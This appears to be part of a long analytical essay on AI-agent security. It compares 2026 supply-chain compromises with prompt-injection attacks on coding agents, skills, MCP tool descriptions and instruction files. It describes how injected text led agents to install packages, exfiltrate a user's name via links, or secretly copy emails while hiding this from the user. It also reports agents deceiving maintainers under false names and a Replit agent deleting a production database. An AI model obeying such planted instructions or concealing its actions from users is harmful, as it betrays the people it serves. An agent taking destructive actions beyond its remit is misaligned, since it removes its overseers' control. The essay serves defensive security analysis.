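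The list therefore shows that practitioners find it useful to plan for the two risks separately, but not that the risks have separate causes. OWASP's press release goes further, quoting project co-chair Steve Wilson on "a different class of threats". Wilson was also chief product officer of the security company Exabeam, and OWASP (2025) printed endorsements from several vendors, one of which promoted its own product for governing agents. Security companies have a commercial interest in calling the problem new, although those that scan packages have an interest in calling it old.

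The academic survey *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) goes further, claiming that certain threats to agents have "no direct analogues" in traditional software security. One is a document that corrupts an agent's memory and affects an unrelated task weeks later. Another is a malicious MCP server that looks legitimate and steals data through instructions hidden in its tool descriptions. But attackers have long written malicious code that activates at a later date, and fake versions of legitimate packages are a standard supply-chain attack. Chu's examples differ mainly in that the attacker can use ordinary prose, the difference David C had already identified.

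### Phishing with a different victim

People obey deceptive text too. An attacker persuaded Axios's maintainer to install malware without exploiting any flaw in how his computer separated instructions from data. On this view, prompt injection is phishing aimed at a program. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded an agent that used both methods in one campaign. According to Willison's account, the agent emailed a project's maintainers under false names and planted an instruction for coding agents in a bug report.

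Anthropic has some evidence that human approval is a weak safeguard. In a study Willison describes, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before taking certain actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands.

The study shows that asking a person to approve every action is a weak defence, and that a fair comparison can't assume an alert employee. It doesn't show that people are easier to mislead than agents. The developers were approving one request after another, which makes people careless, and were not reading a message from a stranger. The study also compared them with a checker that Anthropic sells as part of its product.

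The best reply to the phishing objection is that attackers can rehearse and reuse attacks on agents. An attacker can't practise on a particular employee without risking discovery, but can often get access to the model the victim uses, try hundreds of wordings in private, and send only the one that works. That wording may also work on other companies' agents that run the same model.

A low success rate is less reassuring at scale. If an injected instruction works once in every hundred attempts and a thousand agents read it, about ten will follow it. Phishers also benefit from scale, but a phisher has to persuade someone to interrupt their work, while an agent may encounter the instruction in the middle of a task and have the access to carry it out immediately.

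Agents can also accept requests that most people would find absurd. Willison describes an attack by Ayush Paul on the Claude chat assistant, which could visit links but could not make up web addresses. On his site, Paul claimed that the assistant had to identify its user by following links one letter at a time. The assistant did so, spelling out the user's name, home city and employer in a form that the site could record. A person might have typed their name into a fake login form, but would probably have been suspicious if asked to spell it out by following links. Anthropic has since closed this route.

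Agents are sometimes suspicious, though. In another attack described on Willison's blog, Claude sometimes noticed malware it had started and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the command. The phishing comparison therefore works well for a single deception, but less well for an attacker who can rehearse on an exact copy of the victim.

### An attack with no injected instruction

That last attack also shows the limits of David C's argument. On 27 August 2026, Willison described it as a way around Claude Code's defences against prompt injection. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had got the agent to download and unpack an archive, then run code that used base64, a standard Python module. That module depends on another standard module, struct. The archive contained a file named struct.py, which Python loaded instead of its own version. Rehberger said the attack worked 80% of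 the time.

Three days later, Willison added a correction. A reader had pointed out that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website, and Willison agreed. He suggested calling it a "confused environment attack" instead.

Python loads a nearby file if it has the right name, which has caused problems for programmers for years. By the replacement test, a person who unpacked the archive and ran the same code in the same folder would also have run the malware. A model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still have been vulnerable, because the agent never confused the two. Rehberger advised running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access and keeping credentials out of their reach. The same precautions are sensible for a person running unfamiliar code.

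The case doesn't refute David C, who was writing only about prompt injection. But it shows that an attack on an agent can't count as evidence for his argument until someone confirms that the agent obeyed the attacker's text. That may be hard for an outsider to do from a short incident report that says only that the attacker "tricked" the agent.

### Three meanings of "new"

People who disagree about whether agent incidents are new often mean different things by "new". David C is describing a *new flaw*. A language model can't reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the text it is working on, and nobody has a complete fix. The incident in which an agent followed an instruction in a bug report to post a password is new in this sense, even though Hardy would have recognised the outcome. Rehberger's attack and the Axios compromise are not.

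Nesbitt mostly describes an existing problem at a new scale. The flaws he lists in agent platforms are old package-management mistakes, such as letting an archive write files outside its own folder, but with agents nobody is there to notice a broken build and slow the attack down. We can only tell how much worse this makes the flaws by measuring how often and how fast attacks succeed.

A *new actor* is an agent that starts the harm itself. OWASP puts this under "rogue agents", the last item on its list, and gives the example of a coding agent on the Replit platform. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. The example fits OWASP's formal definition badly, because the definition covers "malicious or compromised" agents and no attacker was involved.

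The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were a new kind of actor, but they used weaknesses that a human intruder could also have exploited. Preventing prompt injection entirely would not have stopped them, because no attacker had given them malicious instructions.

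## What caused the recorded compromises

Six compromises from 2026 have enough published detail for the replacement test, which replaces the agent with a person or an ordinary script. All six involved an outside attacker and either AI agents or software that agents depend on. Four could have happened without an agent. In the other two, Cline and PromptMink, an agent may have made the decision that let the attacker in, but nobody has published proof that it did.

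### Microsoft's agent-framework package

On 17 November 2026, an attacker released two malicious versions of the official PyPI package for Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* puts the first release at 20:35 UTC and the second at 21:08, and says both were gone by about 21:20. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI took 31 minutes to quarantine the first version. The attacker uploaded the second two minutes later, so the quarantine had not removed the attacker's ability to publish.

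Python runs certain files in its package folder every time it starts, and the malicious versions of the toolkit added one. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* explains that the malware therefore ran whenever any Python program started in an environment where the toolkit was installed, even if the program didn't use the toolkit. The toolkit kept working normally, so its users had no reason to investigate. The malware copied credentials from files, environment variables and up to 300 other running processes, then requested new ones from cloud services. KBY Technologies reports a warning from the security company JFrog that removing the package with Python's usual uninstall command runs the malware again, because the command starts Python.

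The attack compromised a package that customers use to build agents, but it did not require running a language model. A build server that installed the newest version on a schedule would also have had its credentials stolen.

This verdict covers only what happened after the attacker could publish. Help Net Security found no report that explained how the attacker gained that access. The Register suggested that someone had broken into an administrator's account, but KBY Technologies notes that nobody else has confirmed this. Microsoft said it had made some repositories private while it investigated. At the end of November, it still couldn't say when it would reopen the Agent Framework repository, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. Stolen credentials are a reasonable guess, because attackers had used them in May to release a malicious version of another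 Microsoft package, Durable Task. But no published evidence connects the two attacks or shows whether a person or an agent leaked anything in November.

Attackers used the same Durable Task contributor's account again in June, and that attack comes close to being a replacement test because they had prepared for victims both with and without agents. StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for build systems, found four configuration files that all led to the same malware. In one, the attackers told Cursor's coding agent that running the malware was a required step in setting up the project. Another made the code editor VS Code run it when a developer opened the folder, with no agent involved.

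### Nx Console

For 11 minutes on 18 May 2026, Microsoft's extension store for VS Code offered a malicious version of Nx Console, a code editor extension with more than 2.2 million installations. According to the maintainers, as reported by The Hacker News, an earlier security incident had compromised one developer's machine and leaked that person's GitHub credentials. The attacker used them to add malware to the project's official repository, in a commit that belonged to no branch and so did not appear in the project's normal history. The altered extension fetched and ran the malware within seconds of a developer opening any project.

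The maintainers did not describe the earlier incident. SANS Internet Storm Center, relying on reports in other outlets, traces the credentials to the attack on TanStack a week before. If that is right, the attackers logged in with credentials from an earlier supply-chain attack.

Agents were only a target for theft in this case. The malware searched for Claude Code's configuration files, along with password vaults and credentials for npm, GitHub and Amazon's cloud service. The attack would have worked the same way if none of the victims had used an agent. The maintainers said that a "few users" were compromised.

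### The altered Claude Code extension

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent and a marketplace where users can get other companies' extensions. On 29 October 2026, this marketplace served altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. In its first statement, Cursor said up to 5,000 users were affected (CNA, *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*).

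The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user did anything with it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). It added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in over SSH, a standard way to operate a computer remotely, and connected to the attacker's server. The attacker still couldn't have logged in to many Mac and Windows machines, because SSH was off and the malware lacked the administrator rights to turn it on.

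Researchers first reported that the malicious version was on Open VSX, an independent extension store, which would have put people who had never used Cursor at risk, but others disputed this. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, Cursor later said that the attacker had not compromised Open VSX or Anthropic's genuine extension.

On these facts it was an ordinary supply-chain attack. But Cursor published a longer account on 13 November (Le Monde Informatique, *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque*, 2026), and agents have a larger part in it. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* sets out the sequence. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that ran AI models for it, and Fireworks exposed the key. The key opened a storage area containing records of coding-agent sessions,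 mostly from 2025. Some of the records included credentials in readable form, and the attacker used these to get into several online services that Cursor used for its business. The data there included more credentials, some of which users had sent to Cursor's support staff.

Cursor noticed the intrusion, cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed. By then, according to TecnoAndroid, the attacker already had a credential that could publish to the marketplace. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor as saying that the attacker used that credential to put the altered copies directly on the cache that serves the marketplace.

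The last step would have worked with any popular extension, whether or not it contained an agent. The session records are harder to classify. Programmers who work without an agent also handle passwords, but an outside company doesn't usually keep a transcript of their work. Cursor had transcripts because it could train models on the sessions of users who had not turned on its Privacy Mode. The use of agents had therefore created an archive worth stealing, although no agent was tricked and none is reported to have made a bad decision.

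The theft still did not require an agent. An ordinary logging service that recorded passwords by mistake would have been just as useful to the thief, and the customers who sent credentials to support staff were people writing to other people. The thief also needed very few records. Cursor said the exposed API credentials affected less than 0.01% of its customers.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers used Trivy to reach LiteLLM. Trivy is an open-source program that checks software for known security flaws, and many companies run it on their build servers. LiteLLM is a package that lets a program send requests to several AI providers.

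PyPI (2026) reports that an API token leaked through a compromised Trivy dependency, and that malicious versions of LiteLLM and telnyx then appeared on its registry. These versions stole credentials from the machines that installed them. Both projects have since adopted trusted publishing.

On 19 March, attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub build jobs, according to the blog Vibe Agent Making. The blog draws on research by the security company Palo Alto Networks and promotes a product for logging what agents do. Jobs that used the redirected labels then received the attackers' code, even though nobody had changed the jobs. OpenAI's signing workflow had a similar weakness in the Axios case.

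The attackers had the necessary access because Trivy's maintainers had changed only some of their credentials after a separate incident in February. The blog doesn't describe how that incident began, so the replacement test can only start in March. From then on, no step required an agent. A build job ran a scanner, the scanner's code stole a token, and the token was used to release a package.

Vibe Agent Making nevertheless argues that calling this a supply-chain attack misses something important. It repeats a newsletter's report that a coding agent, running without permission prompts, updated itself to the infected version of Trivy before anyone noticed. This may well have happened, but the blog also says that more than 100,000 automated build pipelines used Trivy, and those don't ask a person for permission either. The blog is more persuasive when it concedes that the old label helped,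 because registries, GitHub and security companies could immediately use their existing procedures for supply-chain attacks.

### Cline's triage agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up a second AI agent to sort the many issues (public bug reports and requests) that people file on GitHub. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, any GitHub user could start the second agent by opening an issue, and that agent could run commands. An attacker could therefore write an issue title that induced it to run the attacker's code.

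On its own, this would have achieved little, because the job that ran the agent couldn't change Cline's source code and didn't have the tokens for publishing new versions. But that job shared a cache with the one that published a test version of Cline every night. A cache stores files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. An attacker could fill it with more than 10 GB of junk, which would make GitHub delete the older files, and then save malicious files under the names the nightly job expected. When the nightly job loaded them, it would run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

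The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and described it in *Clinejection*. He tested the first step on a copy of Cline's repository, using a title that posed as an error message and asked for a package to be installed. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.5, complied in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The email assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts ran the next version of the model, which may be more resistant, but the tasks also differ. Installing a package is normal for an agent investigating a bug, whereas answering email rarely involves sending a secret to a stranger.

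Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline, but nobody dealt with it until he published the details on 9 February. The maintainers then removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and began replacing their tokens, but they deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They did check, but Rizwan says the npm page they used showed no active tokens.

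On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program with an install script that added OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, to the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. By then, users had downloaded the compromised version roughly 4,000 times, according to a StepSecurity count reported by The Hacker News. The damage was slight because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the script did not start it.

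### How firmly the flaw is tied to the bad release

The Hacker News describes how text in an issue could lead to a stolen token, then writes that "this is exactly what happened". The people closest to the incident are more careful. Cline's security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), attributes the release to a compromised npm token but does not explain how it was compromised. Rizwan describes the token as exposed and presents the flaw in the triage agent as the cause, but does not say outright who took the token, when, or how.

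Khan has the best evidence for a link. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way that matched the traces left by Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool Khan had written and made public. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed him and claimed to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token. The bad release came a week later.

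He calls the triage agent the most obvious way in but says this is "unclear", and he only presumes that whoever released version 2.3.0 exploited the same flaw. The timing gives this explanation some support. The maintainers removed the agent within half an hour of his post, so a thief who came in through it almost certainly did so before he posted, and the strange failures happened the week before. But neither he nor Rizwan identifies a real issue whose title contained an attacker's instructions.

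It is established that the flaw existed, that exploiting it worked in a test, and that someone used a stolen token to make the release. Someone probably poisoned the cache. They likely reached it by misleading the agent, but this is unproven.

If they did, the first step depended on the agent, since a keyword script would not have acted on instructions in the issue title. A human maintainer could have made the same mistake by installing an unfamiliar package while trying to reproduce a bug. But the maintainer would first have had to take an interest in the issue, and would probably have grown wary after a second odd request. The agent read every issue that anyone filed, so a stranger could keep trying.

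The remaining steps didn't need an agent, and people made two of the most damaging mistakes. Nobody acted on Khan's report for 39 days, and the maintainers then failed to revoke the right token on 9 February. If they had revoked it, nobody could have used it on the 17th, whatever the agent had done in January.

Rizwan writes that giving a language model a command line while it processes text from strangers is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". On that view, Cline's maintainers made the old mistake of granting excessive permissions. Few maintainers would knowingly give every GitHub user that access to their build system, but Cline's did so in effect, presumably because they expected the model to sort issues without following instructions in them. The permission was excessive only because the flaw that David C describes made that expectation wrong. Khan and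 Rizwan both conclude that the individual techniques were familiar and that their combination made the case different.

### PromptMink

In the PromptMink campaign, the agent had a more ordinary job, choosing a dependency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* summarises ReversingLabs' research on the campaign. In February 2026, a project building an automated cryptocurrency trader added an npm package called @validate-sdk/v2. The package looked like a data validation tool but stole secrets that gave the attackers access to funds. ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to a North Korean group that has targeted cryptocurrency developers since 2018.

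The packages that developers saw looked like useful cryptocurrency tools, but the attackers put the malware in other packages that these depended on. When a registry removed a malicious package, the attackers could replace it without changing the one developers saw. Researchers counted more than 60 packages and over 300 versions in seven months.

Two details suggest that an agent was involved. Claude Opus reportedly co-authored the change that added the package, and ReversingLabs says that attackers are increasingly designing packages to appeal to AI coding assistants. A package's documentation is the obvious place to do this, because an assistant comparing packages will often read it and may accept its claims without checking them.

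Neither detail shows that the agent chose the package. A coding agent can be credited as a co-author whether it wrote one line or all of the code. The programmer may have already picked the package and told Claude to add it, or the agent may have searched npm, relied on the documentation and installed the package unsupervised. The magazine also does not report whether anyone reviewed the change before the project accepted it.

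A person could easily have made the same choice. Developers were installing malware presented as useful tools before agents chose packages for them. A programmer who checked only the package itself would also have missed malware hidden in one of its dependencies. If agents make a difference, it is in how often the trick works, because an attacker can test a package description on the same assistant that the victims use. Nobody has published a comparison of how often developers with and without an assistant install such packages, which would show whether this testing helps.

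PromptMink also shows that agents can be misled in different ways. An agent that follows a command hidden in a package's documentation has confused data with instructions, while one that accepts a false claim that the package is reliable has only judged badly, as a person might. A model that never confused data with instructions could therefore still choose the wrong package.

### The six cases compared

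The table records what the published accounts support. "Caught" means the attack would also have succeeded against a person or an ordinary script doing the agent's job.

| Case | Entry point | Agent's role | Would a person in its place have been caught? | Missing conventional control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's agent-framework (November) | Unknown; the attacker could publish to PyPI | Compromised product | Yes | Unknown at Microsoft; for users, a fixed package version |
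| Nx Console (May) | A developer's stolen GitHub credentials | None; its settings were among the things stolen | Yes | Replacing the credentials promptly after the earlier incident |
| Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace (October) | A key exposed by Fireworks AI, then credentials in stored agent sessions | Compromised product; agent records also supplied credentials | Yes, though fewer credentials might have been in storage | Removing secrets from stored records; closer limits on the outside company's key |
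| Trivy and LiteLLM (March) | Credentials still valid after a February incident | None needed from March onwards | Yes | Replacing every credential; fixed identifiers for build components |
| Cline (February) | A stolen npm token, probably reached through text in an issue | Probably a misled deputy | Possibly, but less easily | Least privilege for the triage agent; a separate cache for releases; revoking the right token |
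| PromptMink (February) | A malicious package disguised as a useful tool | Possibly a misled deputy | Probably; how often is unknown | Reviewing new dependencies, including indirect ones |

For the first four rows, the stronger evidence that these are old problems is in the fourth column, because the attack would still have worked with a person or a script in the agent's place. The last column, which lists a familiar control for every row, also seems to support this view, but it is weaker evidence. An attack consists of many steps, and blocking any of them would have stopped it, so investigators can almost always find such a control afterwards. Cline's attacker needed a shared cache, for example, but that doesn't mean the cache was the cause and the misled agent was incidental.

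Cline had adopted a safer way to publish releases but had not disabled the old one. Its earlier releases had come from an automated build system with signed attestations, but StepSecurity notes that version 2.3.0 came from a user account and had no attestation. Plate (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, concludes that the attacker bypassed the project's trusted publishing by using a long-lived token that still worked.

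### Why the six cases can't be turned into percentages

The cases include only incidents that vendors and maintainers chose to publish, so they can't show that two-thirds of all agent compromises are ordinary supply-chain attacks.

Supply-chain attacks are unusually easy for outsiders to find. A malicious release sits on a public registry, where security companies scan new packages within minutes and have a commercial reason to announce what they find. Three such companies caught the malicious versions of Microsoft's package. When an agent follows a hidden instruction in an email and forwards a customer's file, it leaves no such public record. The company running the agent may be the only one able to notice, and it may miss the incident or choose not to disclose it. Published cases therefore probably overstate how common malicious packages are relative to misled agents.

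There is also a bias in the other direction, because incidents involving AI attract more attention. If the attacker in the Cursor incident had altered a text-formatting extension instead, the attack would have been the same, but it probably wouldn't appear in discussions of agent security. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out.

### What incident reports would need to record

The uncertainty in the Cline and PromptMink cases comes from gaps in the records, and better incident reports could remove much of it. Reports often name the tool but not who was using it. The most useful addition would be a record of whether an agent or a person made each important decision, such as choosing the package, running the command that installed it, and approving the change.

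When an agent made the decision, investigators would also need to know what it had read and what it had permission to do. For PromptMink, the session log would show whether the programmer named the package or Claude proposed it. For Cline, the triage agent's logs from late January might contain an issue title followed by a command that no maintainer would have wanted. If they don't, the thief probably reached the cache another way.

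Companies would have to remove passwords from such logs before storing them, or they would recreate the archive that Cursor's attacker used. The logs would let investigators run the replacement test by giving the same agent the same task several times, with and without the attacker's text, and giving the task to a few programmers as well. If the agent installs the malicious package only when the text is present, and the programmers seldom install it, then the agent's judgement was a cause of the compromise. If the agent installs it with or without the text, and the programmers install it too, the package would have had victims anyway.

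## What an agent adds to the things that can be attacked

Most of the six compromises used routes that attackers had before agents existed. The exception was probably Cline's, where the thief seems to have got in through the title of a bug report. Agents also read skills, tool descriptions from MCP servers, instruction files that come with a project, and package documentation, and they sometimes try to install packages whose names a model made up. Each of these gives outsiders a new way to influence what happens on a programmer's machine. The risk depends on how often attackers use them and what the agent can reach.

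### The parts of a skill

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, starts with a short header that gives the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents load this material in stages to save space. An agent first reads only the headers, then the full instructions of a skill that seems to fit the task, and runs the scripts only if it needs them. In the paper's collection, 88.5% of skills had no scripts.

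A skill's description determines whether the agent opens it. If a user with twenty skills asks for a slide deck, the model compares the request with the twenty descriptions and picks the closest match. An attacker who claims that a skill handles every kind of document will therefore get it opened often, even if the description contains no harmful instruction. Packages have long had misleading descriptions too, but a programmer usually picks a package once, while a model may choose among skills again for every task.

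A skill's written instructions can do harm without any code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill that told the agent to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient whenever a message went to several people. It also told the agent not to ask the user's permission or mention the extra address. The agent would have sent these copies with its normal email tool, so a scanner looking for malicious code would have found nothing. Another skill, for the chat service Slack, told the agent never to use its tool for asking the user questions.

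Scripts are the part of a skill that most resembles an ordinary package. One arithmetic skill in the same study included a calculator script that also opened a reverse shell. An attacker could put that script in an npm package with few changes.

Some attacks need both text and code. In one, an attacker copied a legitimate skill for making presentations and added three lines to the original 484. The new lines told the agent to run a "backup" script that secretly uploaded the user's files. The agent ran the script only because of those lines. An office worker following the same instructions would probably have run it too.

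### Tool descriptions, instruction files and documentation

An attacker can steer an agent through the description of a tool on an MCP server, as in the demonstration Nesbitt describes. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tencent, points out that the server is also ordinary code with the usual flaws.

The claim that attacks through tool descriptions have no equivalent in traditional software is only partly true. One example offered for it is the rug pull, in which a server's owner changes a tool after users have come to trust it. Makers of browser extensions have done the same. Another is tool shadowing, in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses a different tool. A weather tool's description might say that all emails must also go to a certain address, and the agent might obey when it next uses the email tool. It is harder to find a precedent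 for this, because the weather tool's code never touches the email tool.

Like most packages, a server also doesn't have to declare what it will access. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that a server offering to search files could also run any command, and that the protocol cannot detect or prevent this.

Many coding agents look for a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md when they start work in a folder, and add its contents to their standing instructions. Programmers use these files to explain how to run the tests or name variables. The files come with a project's code, so anyone who downloads a stranger's project and starts an agent in it may be giving the agent the stranger's instructions. The attackers who used the Durable Task contributor's account in June 2026 relied on this when they told Cursor's agent that running their malware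 was part of the setup.

Other configuration files work without the model having to follow, or even read, an instruction. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a skill that used hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set points, such as before or after each tool call. These hooks sent the results of the agent's work to outside servers. They are much closer to the VS Code file in the June attack, which ran the same malware when a developer opened the folder.

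Package documentation is the most indirect of these inputs, because the agent usually reads it only when considering a package or trying to make one work. An attacker can put a command in it, or just a flattering claim like those that may have helped PromptMink. Programmers read documentation too, so agents add exposure through how much of it they read and how readily they act on it.

### Package names that models invent

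Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If a model keeps producing the same plausible name, an attacker can register a package under that name and wait for someone to install it. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues tested this on 16 code-writing models, the newest from 2024. The models named about 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of those names were invented. The average was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. The researchers then took prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. 43% of the names came back every time. An attacker could have learned which names to register by asking a model many ordinary programming questions.

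These rates are out of date and don't apply to the agents of 2026. The models in the test wrote code without trying to install anything, whereas an agent can search the registry. If it tries to install a package that doesn't exist, it gets an error and can look for the right one. But once an attacker registers the missing package's name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error.

An invented package name can also outlast the model that produced it. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido described react-codeshift, a nonexistent npm package whose name seems to blend those of two real tools. The name had appeared in a set of agent skills, which people had copied into more than 200 code repositories. Eriksen registered it so that an attacker couldn't. A newer model that never invented names could still have tried to install the package, because the skill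 included the instruction to do so.

Attackers may already be reserving package names for future attacks. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, found "hundreds" of registered but empty package names that it believes are meant for this. The article doesn't say how many are names that models invent and how many are misspellings that people might type.

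To measure the current rate, researchers would have to test agents the way programmers use them. They could give an agent realistic tasks and access to a registry, then count the nonexistent packages it tries to install, excluding names it corrects before installing anything.

### Two very different counts of bad skills

Two widely cited figures on harmful skills, 26.1% and about 0.16%, come from teams led by Yi Liu.

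The larger figure comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that list skills from public GitHub repositories. They removed duplicates, nearly empty entries, skills in other languages and skills whose repositories had disappeared, leaving 31,132. The percentage is a share of those 31,132 skills, though Bhardwaj applies it to all 42,447.

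Two tools then searched the skills' text and code for suspicious patterns, such as hidden instructions or code that reads passwords, and flagged 12,847 skills. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reviewed these and kept 8,126, or 26.1% of all the skills searched. On 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the system's flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the skills it should have flagged.

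The researchers say each of these skills has at least one "vulnerability", but they use the word for malware, careless programming and merely risky habits. Almost half of the flagged skills had only low-severity problems, such as a dependency not pinned to a specific version. Many npm packages would presumably be flagged for the same reason. Security testing tools also triggered the scanner because they are supposed to look for passwords.

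The researchers thought 5.2% of all the skills had patterns strongly suggesting malicious intent. But when they examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23.

The smaller figure comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues, who looked for skills that actually did something malicious. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from the same two sites and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake credentials, for up to 60 seconds at a time, and recorded which files it opened and where it sent data. This flagged 762 skills. Two researchers reviewed those independently and agreed that 157 were malicious. The sites have since removed all of them.

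The first figure is the share of skills that deserve a closer look, and the second is the share that researchers caught misbehaving. A company deciding how thoroughly to review skills might use the first, but only the second is evidence of how many attackers there are.

The second figure is also a minimum. The researchers checked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. If the same share applies to the rest, there were about 78 more malicious skills, for a rate of 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained trigger-activated code that did nothing during the test. The paper doesn't establish how much of that code was malicious. If all of it was, the same extrapolation would give a rate of about 4%. Nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

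### How much the store matters

Studies of other stores and dates give very different rates.

| Source | Where and when | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Two sites, December 2025 | Skills with any risky pattern | 8,126 of 31,132 (26.1%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | The same sites, January 2026 | Skills confirmed as malicious after a test run | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |

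*Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills out of 2,857, or 11.9%, on ClawHub, a store for users of the OpenClaw agent. That is more than seventy times the January rate, but 335 of the 341 came from one campaign. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload a skill.

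Counts for ClawHub alone also vary. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports only 76 confirmed cases from an archive of the store. That number counts republished copies separately but leaves out any skills that the scanner flagged and the researchers didn't have time to review.

*MalSkills* (2026) covers seven registries and reports 400 confirmed malicious skills. The name of its collection suggests that it contains about 150,000 skills, so the confirmed cases would be roughly 0.3% of the total. Of the 400, 262 were in three registries that claim to check skills for security problems.

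A few prolific attackers strongly affect all these rates. In the January study, one publisher had uploaded 85 of the 157 malicious skills, most of them posing as products of well-known brands. Without that publisher, the rate falls to about 0.07%. The rates therefore reflect how easy a store is to flood more than how dangerous skills are in general.

Skill stores are hard to compare fairly with npm or PyPI. Security companies usually count all the malicious packages they have found over several years, including those the registry has removed, whereas the skill studies mostly count what was in a store on a particular date. Dividing the security companies' totals by the number of packages available today would exaggerate the rate. Most users also never see most of the entries in a store, so a better comparison would be the share of *installations* that were malicious in the same month, but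 stores rarely publish reliable figures for this.

### Harm in the text and harm from the text

Liu, Chen and colleagues report that 84.2% of the harmful elements in the 157 skills they studied were in SKILL.md and 8.5% were in code files. They say ordinary packages don't face this kind of attack, because package managers don't treat documentation as instructions.

But an attack written in a text file may still be an ordinary one. The most common harmful element, about a quarter of the total, was a step that downloaded and ran code from elsewhere. Attackers have put such steps in install scripts for years. Of the 157 skills, 118 had at least one such step, while only 24 told the agent to override its instructions or safety rules. A wider group of techniques for manipulating the agent, including telling it to hide things from the user, made up 33.1% of the harmful elements, a substantial share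 but much less than 84.2%.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most were familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting, "not a new class of attack". A few, however, rewrote the agent's description of what it was and what it should do.

The large ClawHub campaign was aimed mainly at people rather than agents. The skills had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install something first. Mac users who followed them copied a command into the Terminal, which installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. A person could fall for this even if no agent read the skill, although they might never have visited the store if they hadn't had an agent to extend.

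### Skills that turn bad later

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign from July 2026 that combined several of these methods. On 2 July, an attacker copied all of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a very similar name. By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh, a registry run by the web company Vercel, and people were installing them, though the skills were still harmless.

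On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide containing a command that downloaded and ran malware. By then the skills were on the registry's list of trending items. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and told the agent to open the guide only if Paperclip needed installing, so a reviewer who read only the first file would have seen nothing wrong. Some skills referred the agent to another skill, which referred it to the guide.

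The registry showed more than 1.7 million installations by the time Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August. That total is not a count of victims, because the registry adds up installations of several related skills and counts repeat installations by the same user, and because installing a skill didn't necessarily run the malware. Zenity, which has a commercial interest in the problem, says it doesn't know how many people were affected.

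The same attacker also put malware in two PyPI packages. Other researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed up for 22 days. Because the attacker and the purpose were the same, this is good evidence that the difference lay partly in how closely people were watching each store. Even after the two packages were spotted, though, PyPI recorded downloads of both until 26 July.

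Zenity found four ways to start the malware. In one, an agent followed the skill's instructions. The other three were using one of the Python packages, running an install script, and using certain functions of the altered Paperclip program, and none of these required an agent to obey any text. A programmer might also have pasted the command from the setup guide, since many legitimate tools are installed that way.

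### Credentials that skills leak by accident

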